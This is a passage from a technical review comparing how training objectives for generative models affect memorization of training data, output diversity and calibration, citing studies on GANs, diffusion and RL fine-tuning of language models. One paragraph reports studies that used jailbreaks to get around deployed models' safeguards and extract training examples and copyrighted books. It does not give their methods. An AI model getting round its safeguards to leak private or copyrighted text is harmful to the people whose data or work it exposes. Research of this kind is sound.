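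LLaDA-8B's results are consistent with the smaller diffusion model having learned less. With the same kind of objective and the same pass over the emails, LLaDA yielded 179 addresses, 11 times as many as the smaller model. It had about seven times as many parameters and used roughly a hundred times as much compute. Luo and colleagues also report that it trained on about 150 times as many tokens, 2.3 trillion against 15.6 billion. But the smaller model's $10^{21}$ operations would normally be enough to train 1.1 billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens, so the true ratio is probably nearer 15. LLaDA's original training data is not public either, and may already have included these widely copied emails.

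The difference between 213 and 16 is useful to a developer choosing between the two methods at a fixed budget, but it does not show that the autoregressive objective causes more copying at equal quality. To test that, researchers would have to train both models until they were equally good on unseen emails, then try to extract addresses using only the preceding text and using the text on both sides.

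### The objective compared with other causes

Other changes seem to affect copying more than the choice of objective does. The rows below use different measures of copying, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| What changed | Type of model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, from GAN to diffusion, at equal FID | Published CIFAR-10 models | 150 to 301 copied images |
| Objective, from diffusion to autoregressive | 1.1-billion-parameter language models | 16 to 213 addresses |
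| Dataset, from 50,000 images to 1,000, with longer training | Image diffusion | 0% to over 90% copies |
| Random labels added | Image diffusion | 0% to over 65% copies |
| Size, from 170 million to 1.1 billion parameters | Text diffusion | 2 to 16 addresses |
| Generation, from one step to one step per token | LLaDA-8B | 9 to 179 addresses |
| Near-duplicates removed | Image diffusion | 1,280 to 986 copied images |

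On images, changing the objective roughly doubled the number of copies, while changing the dataset took a diffusion model from producing no copies to producing almost only copies. On text, changing the objective had a much larger effect, about as large as the combined effect of more parameters and more training in LLaDA-8B. One would expect this if the objective mainly changes how quickly a model learns individual examples. Likelihood, diffusion and adversarial training all have the same optimum, a model that only copies its training data, but they can differ in how quickly they approach it.

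Model size affects how easily training images can be identified, even among models of similar quality. Carlini and colleagues trained diffusion models with 25 to 130 million parameters to similar FIDs. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, they could identify 17% of the training images for the smallest model and 43% for the largest, with an uneven trend in between. Quality also had a large effect. As one type of model improved during training, the share of training images they could identify at a false-alarm rate of 1% rose from 7% to nearly 100%.

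Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that copying by autoregressive models increases consistently with model size and with the number of times a passage occurs in the data, as Luo and colleagues note. Repetition also affects how to interpret the Enron result. An address can occur in many messages, so the model may be trained on it dozens of times in one pass over the archive.

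Removing duplicates from the training data reduced copying only moderately on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and colleagues deleted 5,275 near-duplicates, about a tenth of the dataset, the number of copied images fell by 23%. They expect a larger benefit for models such as Stable Diffusion, where copying was more closely tied to duplication.

### Copying after post-training

Post-training teaches a chatbot to refuse some requests for copyrighted or private text. A loss or reward that favours refusals makes the model less likely to recite a book when someone asks for it, but does not require removing the text from the model's parameters.

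Attacks on commercial models show that at least some memorized training data remains after post-training. Luo and colleagues review two such studies. Nasr and colleagues (2025) got around the safeguards of deployed systems and extracted training examples at scale. Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used particular prompts and jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to defeat a model's safeguards, to recover substantial parts of copyrighted books nearly word for word. These results show that a refusal is poor evidence that a model has not stored something. They do not show how much memorized data post-training removed, because outsiders cannot usually test the same commercial model before post-training.

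Models can also memorize private text during post-training, and the risk should depend on the objective. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact responses it trains on, so a model can memorize them as it memorizes web pages. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses, and the only new information is the score, so the model is unlikely to learn a passage that it would never write on its own. A GAN's generator similarly learns from the discriminator's feedback on its own outputs. The protection is only partial, because a reward model that had memorized particular answers could steer the language model toward them.

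It is not yet known whether the gap between autoregressive and diffusion language models persists after post-training. Luo and colleagues' two 1.1-billion-parameter models had no chat training, only the pass over the emails. The researchers raise the possibility that SFT and preference optimization, which teach a model to continue from a prompt, could push diffusion models to generate text left to right and make their training data easier to extract.

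## Coverage of the data and variety of output

A model can copy almost nothing from its training data and still leave out much of the data's variety. The objective may be responsible, either because its optimum covers a narrow range of outputs or because training tends to stop at a solution that does. The data may also be responsible, if the examples or preferences a model learns from are too uniform. For GANs, the evidence points to the adversarial loss, and modifying that loss restores most of the missing variety. In language models, both the objective and the data contribute. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty often has an optimum that covers a narrow range of outputs, but in the most detailed study of one model family, the largest loss of variety came with supervised fine-tuning on narrow data.

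### One network trained two ways

A GAN normally gives no probabilities, so it is hard to compare with a likelihood model. In 2017 two groups avoided this problem by using a normalizing flow as the generator. A flow has an exact likelihood, so they could train the same network on either objective. *Flow-GAN* (Grover, Dhar and Ermon, 2017) trained such a model on CIFAR-10 by likelihood, by an adversarial loss, and by a weighted sum of the two. The adversarial loss was the Wasserstein version, in which a second network estimates a distance between real and generated images.

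| Objective | Inception score (higher is better) | Bits per colour value on unseen images (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.92 | 3.54 |
| Adversarial | 5.76 | 8.53 |
| Both | 3.90 | 4.21 |

The Inception score is high when a classifier confidently recognizes each generated image and the images span many classes. The adversarial model did much better on that score but much worse on likelihood. Its likelihood was worse than that of a model that treats all 256 values of a pixel as equally likely, which would need only 8 bits. Its likelihood on both training and unseen images also worsened as training went on, so memorization was not the reason. The optimizer settings differed somewhat between the runs, but hardly enough to explain a gap of five bits.

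Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, found the same thing with photographs of faces. The model trained by maximum likelihood averaged 4.27 bits per colour value on unseen faces and 4.35 on its own samples. The adversarially trained model averaged more than 8 on unseen faces and −1.12 on its own samples. The figure can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1. All 19,867 unseen faces had low probability under the adversarial model, so its high average was not due to a few odd photographs.

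These figures overstate the loss of coverage. Danihelka and colleagues found that the adversarial generator puts its probability on an extremely thin surface within the space of possible images, so a real face can lie very close to that surface and still get almost no probability. Likelihood therefore cannot distinguish a generator that never produces bearded men from one that produces them with slightly wrong pixels.

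The quality scores have the opposite weakness. Grover and colleagues built a crude model that stored every training image and added a little random noise to each. With the right amount of noise, it scored better than the adversarial model on both likelihood and image quality.

### Counting a GAN's faces

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, measured variety more directly, using the birthday paradox. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible birthdays. In general, duplicates become likely once the sample size reaches roughly the square root of the number of possibilities. Arora and Zhang generated a batch of images, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye for duplicates.

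A batch of 400 faces from DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN trained on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that the model could produce fewer than 400², or 160,000, distinct faces, which is fewer than it was trained on. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, batches of 50 were enough to find duplicate cars or frogs, which implies about 2,500 different images of each. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the generator was producing a small set of new images rather than copying its training data.

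Arora and other colleagues had predicted this in earlier theoretical work. If the discriminator has size $n$, the adversarial loss can come within $\epsilon$ of its optimum even when the generator produces only about $n \log n / \epsilon^2$ different images, because the discriminator cannot tell those images from the full distribution. Consistent with this, the estimated number of faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off.

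The test can understate variety, because a generator that produces one particular image 10% of the time will show duplicates quickly, however varied the rest of its output is. Arora and Zhang also could not compare GANs with a likelihood-trained model, because the one they tried produced faces too blurry for anyone to judge whether two were the same. Their results show that GANs of the time lacked variety, but not that a likelihood-trained model with equally sharp images would have had more.

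### An adversarial loss that covers the data

Changing the details of the adversarial game can greatly increase the variety of a generator's output, which suggests that the game does not always reduce variety. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) showed this by training the same small network with the classic loss and with a relativistic one. The test data, StackedMNIST, combines handwritten digits into 1,000 equally common types of image, so a classifier can count how many types a generator produces.

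| Loss | Types produced, out of 1,000 | Reverse KL from the true proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | 693 | 0.93 |
| Relativistic | 1,000 | 0.08 |

With the classic loss, the discriminator scores real and generated images separately. A single boundary may be enough to separate them, and the generator can then lower its loss by moving all its images just across that boundary, even if they end up in the same place. The relativistic loss compares each generated image with a real one, so the discriminator has to keep a boundary near every real image, and a generator that leaves some of them out incurs a higher loss. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the classic loss has exponentially many local minima where the generator has dropped part of the data, and that the relativistic loss has none.

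A good loss landscape doesn't guarantee that training will reach its lowest point. The relativistic loss worked only with two penalties that keep the discriminator's output from changing too sharply, one at real images and one at generated images. Without the penalty at generated images, training broke down under either loss.

Both losses have the same optimum, a generator that matches the data. The 307 types were therefore missing because training got stuck before reaching that optimum. This is consistent with the view that an objective's details matter more than its name.

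With a larger, modern network, the relativistic GAN came close to diffusion models in recall on real photographs. Recall is the share of real images with a close match among the generated ones. On small ImageNet images it was 0.59, against about 0.63 for many diffusion models and 0.48 for BigGAN-deep, an older GAN. Huang and colleagues have not tested the relativistic GAN on high-resolution ImageNet or on large text-to-image models, so a gap could reappear there.

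### The target of KL-penalized reinforcement learning

For GANs the target includes all the variety in the data, and training may fall short of it. In reinforcement learning the target itself can be narrow. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what a language model would look like if training solved the problem perfectly. The optimal policy is the starting model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so the ratio between any two answers is

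$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose a prompt has two good answers that the starting model gives equally often, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and that $\beta$ is 0.02. After training, the better answer is $e^{0.1/0.02} = e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as the other, which gives it 99.3% of the probability. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the ratio is about $10^{43}$. Few people would want a model to discard an answer because it scored 0.9 instead of 1.0, especially when a reward model's scores are noisy.

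When two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1, and the optimal policy keeps the starting ratio between them for any $\beta$. Right answers normally earn equal rewards in RLVR, so if the starting model gives one right answer 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too.

GX-Chen and colleagues also count this as collapse, because they call a distribution varied only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. Dymetman described the same optimum for binary rewards but emphasized that it keeps the starting model's variety among right answers. The mathematics is the same for unequal and equal rewards, but the cause of the narrowness differs. When rewards are unequal and $\beta$ is small, the objective removes variety that the starting model had, whereas when rewards are equal, any narrowness in the target comes from the starting model.

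Whether a KL penalty prevents collapse also depends on the definition of collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that it does, in the sense that every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. In the example at $\beta = 0.001$, the second answer meets this condition with a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, but sampling from the model would practically never produce it.

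### Penalties in the other direction

Forward KL has a reputation for preserving variety, so one might expect a forward penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, to solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it changes the optimal policy to

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards again leave the starting ratio alone. For the two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the formulas give the following probabilities to the weaker answer.

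| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | $4 \times 10^{-44}$ | 0.005 |

Both columns shrink toward zero, which supports the claim that the direction of the penalty does not by itself preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that a forward penalty can have a collapsed target, but the direction still matters because the columns shrink at very different rates. As $\beta$ decreases, the weaker answer's probability falls roughly in proportion to $\beta$ under the forward penalty and exponentially under the reverse penalty. At $\beta = 0.001$, a user who sampled a thousand answers would probably see the weaker one a few times under the forward penalty and never under the reverse penalty.

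Training with a forward penalty provably does not follow the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target, so it is not necessarily "mode-covering".

### Changing the reward to keep rare answers

The ratio formula also suggests a remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues call theirs Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch it takes the answers whose reward exceeds a threshold and picks as an anchor, $z$, the one that the starting model finds most likely. It then replaces the reward of every good answer $y$ with

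$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right).$$

Substituting this into the formula for the optimal policy cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so all the good answers become equally likely. At $\beta = 0.02$, a good answer 15 times rarer than the anchor needs a bonus of only 0.054.

In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. With ordinary training, all but one run ended up giving a single answer. For most, it was 1, which the starting model was already more likely to output. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers almost equally often and earned about the same reward.

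The ordinary runs collapsed further than the theory predicts. Equal rewards should have preserved the starting model's ratio, and a run that settled on 2 would have reversed it. Part of the collapse must therefore have come from training rather than the target, as in Dymetman's small example.

On more realistic tasks the gains were modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on user conversations and tested it on creative questions. The average number of functionally distinct answers was 4.01 for the starting model, 3.96 after GRPO, 4.14 after MARA with a reverse penalty and 4.62 after MARA with a forward penalty, each with a standard error of about 0.25. Scores from a separate reward model also rose. Diversity of meaning, measured from text embeddings, was no better than with GRPO, possibly because MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual responses rather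 than ideas, so an idea that can be phrased in many ways still appears more often. In a drug-discovery task, MARA found between 4% and 12% more high-scoring molecules than a standard method, although not all differences were statistically significant.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reward term and treats the KL penalty as only opposing that term. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads to a policy that gives answers in proportion to their rewards. In the running example, the policy would give the two answers about 53% and 47% of the time.

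### Evidence that the divergence matters

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues. In *The Choice of Divergence*, they name reverse KL as a primary cause of lost variety in RLVR and report that forward KL prevents much of the loss. They first had the starting model attempt each training prompt eight times. On prompts that it nearly always solved, they trained only with a forward KL penalty, computed on the starting model's correct answers. On all other prompts, they used only the reward.

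The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to write database queries. The Bird test matches the training data, Spider contains queries for other databases, and the last column averages scores on six mathematics tests, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
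|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| Reward only (GRPO) | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| With reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| With forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

Forward and reverse KL did equally well on the task the model was trained for. Forward KL did better on Spider and in mathematics, so its main benefit was to stop the model from forgetting other skills. When Li and colleagues trained models on mathematics instead, forward KL did better on the trained task too, by 2.4 percentage points for a Qwen model and 4.8 for a Llama model.

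The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Li and colleagues apply their penalty on prompts where no reward pulls the model away from its starting point. The optimum on those prompts is to keep giving the starting model's correct answers, so GX-Chen and colleagues' argument about narrow targets does not apply. A forward KL computed on the starting model's answers also amounts to supervised fine-tuning on those answers, and Li and colleagues describe it as a way of rehearsing old knowledge.

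Li and colleagues attribute the lost variety to the mode-seeking direction of reverse KL, while GX-Chen and colleagues hold that variety depends mainly on the penalty weight, the rewards and the starting model. Li and colleagues' full method differs from the usual one in the direction of the penalty, the prompts it covers and the source of the answers, so settling the disagreement would require a test that changes only the direction.

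A later method's results are similarly hard to interpret. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also blame reverse KL in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, and add a term to GRPO that they present as an approximation to forward KL. For each group of sampled answers, the term pushes the model's relative probabilities toward a distribution proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$, where $\alpha > 0$. Solution quality on a set of hard optimization problems rose from 40.1% to 43.9%. But the term measures the gap by squared error, which is the same in both directions. By their analysis, plain GRPO corresponds to the limit where $\alpha$ goes to zero and the target contains only the best answer. Their method replaces that target with a broader one, so its success supports GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation at least as well as the one that blames reverse KL.

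### Typical answers in preference data

Some of the narrowness comes from the people who rate the answers. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues trace lost variety to typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes this as annotators' tendency to prefer responses that are already likely under a base model, even when the responses are equally correct. A reward model that learned those preferences perfectly would therefore still favour conventional answers, and collecting more of the same preferences would not help.

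The ratio formula shows how such a bias interacts with the objective. Suppose two answers are equally good, the starting model gives them 60% and 40% of the time, and typicality adds 0.1 times the logarithm of an answer's probability to its reward. At $\beta = 0.02$, training raises the starting ratio of 1.5 to the sixth power, and the more typical answer ends up with 92%. At $\beta = 1$, it ends up with 61%. An unbiased reward would leave the split at 60 to 40 in both cases. The skew in this example therefore depends on both the bias, which comes from the data, and the penalty weight, which determines how much the bias matters.

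If preference training hides variety without erasing it, the right prompt should bring it back. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking a model for several answers along with their probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picking one at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or somewhat worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 93.8% of them within 100 answers when asked for probabilities too, and 92.4% when asked only for a list. For GPT-4o the figures were 87.2% and 92.8%. The probabilities are therefore not essential, but both kinds of prompt draw out far more variety than a single answer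 reveals.

### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, provide the most detailed evidence for the role of data. They studied 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summarization, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. They generated 16 outputs per prompt, converted them into embeddings that represent their meaning, and averaged the distances between pairs of embeddings.

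The checkpoints come from three lines of training. Think, a reasoning model, went through SFT on 2.3 million reasoning traces generated by two other models. Instruct, which answers directly, went through SFT on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero was trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

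| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

An objective's effect on variety is not always the same, as the difference between the first two rows shows. DPO removed almost six times as much diversity from Instruct as from Think, which already had little diversity before DPO. Reinforcement learning slightly raised diversity in one model line and lowered it in the other.

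Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62% of its diversity, rather than from the base model. After this second round, 38% was still missing, so fine-tuning on broader data had restored a good part of the variety. We therefore can't tell how much the broader data would reduce the diversity of a fresh base model. However, the same next-token loss lowered diversity with one dataset and raised it with another. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* similarly finds that SFT has no built-in tendency toward collapse and can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

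RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence than it appears, because its training changed the model much less than the other lines' training did. Most RL-Zero runs used about 105,000 prompts, while the other lines also trained on millions of SFT examples. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. On story prompts, RL-Zero kept essentially all of the base model's diversity, but a judge preferred its stories only half the time, as one would expect if training had barely changed them. A fair test would compare the lines at equal quality, or at least after equal amounts of training.

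The reinforcement learning in all three lines also had no KL penalty, so GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy does not apply to it, and how much variety survives depends on the course of training. On GSM8K, Instruct's reinforcement learning still removed 37% of the base model's diversity. The reward mattered too, since RL-Zero models kept 99% when rewarded for following instructions and 88% when rewarded for code that passed tests.

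Think and Instruct lost variety at different stages but ended at nearly the same level. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data affects when and how sharply variety falls, while raising the final level may require a different objective. The similar endpoints could reflect a shared limit set by the objectives, but they could also arise because the two lines had much in common, including the SFT that Instruct inherited from Think and the pool of prompts used for DPO.

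To test whether the reasoning format had reduced diversity, the Think models were also made to answer without reasoning first. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18%, and diversity did not recover there or on almost any other task. This is consistent with the results on prompting for lists, because a model that repeats itself across separate answers may still avoid repetition within one list, where it can see what it has already written.

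### Lost errors and lost right answers

Training can reduce the diversity of a model's output by removing errors, which benefits the user. If a base model gives nine matching right answers and seven different wrong ones, removing the errors makes its output much more uniform and also much better. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a real loss of variety on tasks with checkable answers, by measuring diversity among all 16 outputs and then among only the correct ones. The part of the drop that remains among the correct outputs is the real loss of variety.

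| Task | Share of the drop that persists among correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

Most of the variety lost on HumanEval was among programs that did not work, while most of the variety lost on IFEval was among acceptable responses. Think also kept more variety among its correct answers than Instruct did, although its total diversity had fallen more sharply during SFT. Ranking training methods by total diversity can therefore be misleading about the variety that users value.

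Narrowing among correct answers is a practical disadvantage because people often sample a model several times and take the most common answer. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4. Think had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time, but among models with similar accuracy, those with more varied correct answers also gained more. On HumanEval, Instruct solved fewer problems than Think on the first attempt (81% against 88%) but more within 16 attempts (98% against 96%). Repeated sampling is a poor safeguard against errors that a model makes nearly every time. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate.

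Contested questions have no agreed correct answers, so no one can tell how much of the diversity lost on them was errors and how much was legitimate views. The Think model lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics. In a separate test for contradictions, its answers to the same PRISM question still often contradicted one another, while the Instruct model's mostly did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a range of positions or mere inconsistency.

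## Calibration of a model's confidence

Reinforcement learning that makes a model repeat one answer also raises the probability it gives to that answer, whether or not the answer is right, so a loss of variety can appear as overconfidence. Theory links calibration to the training objective more directly than it links any other safety property. Log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true probabilities, while a reward for correct answers is highest when the model always gives its best guess. Most experiments fit this theory. Base language models are well calibrated when they answer directly, and they usually become overconfident after preference optimization or reinforcement learning. But calibration also depends on the training data, the style of answer and how researchers measure confidence.

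### Log loss and rewards for accuracy

Suppose a model faces many questions that look alike to it, each with two possible answers, and answer A is right 60% of the time. If the model gives A a probability of $q$, its expected log loss and its expected reward for correct answers are

$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.$$

| Probability given to A | Expected log loss | Expected reward |
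|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.598 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.60 |

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A is correct 60% of the time, and a model answers A with probability $q$. The expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when $q$ is 0.6, the true rate, because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule. If the model is instead given a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward rises linearly with $q$, so it is highest when the model always answers A and shows no doubt. That model has an expected reward of 0.60, compared with 0.52 for a model that samples its answers in proportion to their true probabilities.

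The same problem affects a model that could decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) points out that if a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, even a wild guess has a better expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines grade this way. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. At $t = 0.9$ a mistake loses nine points, so guessing has a better expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 90% sure. The usual RLVR reward also encourages guessing, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes, though researchers have designed others that reward calibrated confidence as well as correctness.

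### Calibrated models still make errors

Kalai and colleagues also give a simple argument for why pretraining should produce calibrated models. Take the set $A$ of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Suppose the model generates texts from this set 70% of the time, but they make up only 60% of real text. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in the set by a factor $s$, and adjust all its probabilities so that they again sum to one. The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ has the size

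$$\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|,$$

where $\hat p$ is the model and $p$ the data. In the example $\delta$ is 0.1, and the best choice of $s$, about 0.64, lowers the loss by 0.02 per text. A model at a minimum of its loss has no such improvement left, provided that the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment. This covers a single threshold, so it is a weaker guarantee than a low expected calibration error.

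The argument has an awkward corollary. For error-free training data, Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that contains an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the error rate of a classifier that uses the model's probabilities to separate valid statements from random false ones. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and false statements greatly outnumber valid ones, a model with $\delta = 0$ must make errors in about 20% of its output. A model that made no errors would need a $\delta$ of about 0.2, so it would be poorly calibrated.

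Some classification errors are unavoidable when facts follow no pattern, as with people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model can therefore be well calibrated without being truthful, or the reverse. A model with no information about someone's birthday could give each of the 365 dates the same probability, which would make it perfectly calibrated but almost always wrong. A model that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would state no falsehoods, but its output would match the distribution of human writing badly. A truthful model can still report its confidence accurately. $\delta$ measures how well a model matches its training text, and a model that departs from that text could still be right in about 90% of the answers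 it gives with 90% confidence.

### From tokens to meanings

Log loss applies to tokens, but users want to know whether an answer is right, however the model words it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked whether calibration on tokens carries over to whole answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, the confidence is 70%. They then compared this confidence with how often the most common answer was right.

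Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence would lower its loss. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, it could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every wording of its most likely answer in those cases. They then assume, without a full proof, that pretraining finds all improvements of this kind that are easy to learn. To make the adjustment, the model has to estimate, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer. This is easy for a question about the capital of France and hard for one that requires a long calculation.

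The theory therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It makes no such prediction for base models that reason step by step, or for models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR, since these training methods do not minimize a proper loss on the data. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

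| Model | Style of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A phrase or a sentence | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | Step-by-step reasoning, mathematics | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | A phrase or a sentence | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained | Step-by-step reasoning, mathematics | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on competition-level ones |

They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with SFT were better calibrated than a version with both SFT and DPO. This fits the theory, since SFT uses log loss and DPO does not. However, the DPO stage introduced new data as well as a new loss, so the change in loss may not fully explain the difference.

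The second row of the table shows that the training objective alone does not determine calibration, because the same base models were well calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately. Their underconfidence is fairly harmless. If 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the other 20 are spread across different wrong ones, the confidence is only 60%, but the most common answer is right.

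Larger base models were not better calibrated than smaller ones. Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers seldom publish training details. Among overconfident models, calibration error fell as accuracy rose, mainly because a model that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most five percentage points. Scale can therefore make miscalibration from post-training harder to see without removing its cause.

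Even in theory, log loss does not guarantee calibration if training goes on too long. Developers commonly train image classifiers on log loss too, and some of these classifiers are severely overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference between language models and these classifiers to when developers usually stop training. Developers of language models stop before the loss on unseen text begins to rise, while developers of classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves. When training stops can matter as much as the choice of loss, as is also true for the copying of training images.

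### Before and after post-training

The best-known early evidence comes from charts OpenAI published in 2023, which show GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but its calibration was clearly worse after reinforcement learning. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) had already found that a model trained with RLHF looked very badly calibrated, although a simple correction fixed much of the miscalibration.

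Developers have since stopped reporting calibration results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any. Most of the current evidence therefore comes from smaller open models.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and tracked its confidence on competition problems. Average confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. They measured overconfidence by counting only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeded accuracy, because the ordinary calibration error can fall simply as accuracy improves. This overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so most of it was present before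 reinforcement learning began. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect calibration on long competition problems, even before reinforcement learning.

Ma and colleagues offer two theoretical explanations, both weaker than they look. They state that without a term rewarding variety, any optimal policy gives all its probability to a single response, but their proof shows only that at least one such policy is optimal. Any mixture of right answers does equally well, as Dymetman's example with three right answers illustrated. Overconfidence does not depend on Ma and colleagues' claim, since the only optimal policy in the two-answer example above is to answer A every time.

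Ma and colleagues also argue that in an overconfident model, a step that raises accuracy worsens calibration. They reason that the step shifts probability toward correct answers, which tend to have higher confidence, and so raises average confidence. But their derivation holds accuracy fixed while letting confidence change. If each response keeps its own confidence score, as they assume, the step raises average accuracy by at least as much as average confidence, so the gap between them does not widen. The overconfidence they measured more likely arose because training changed the scores.

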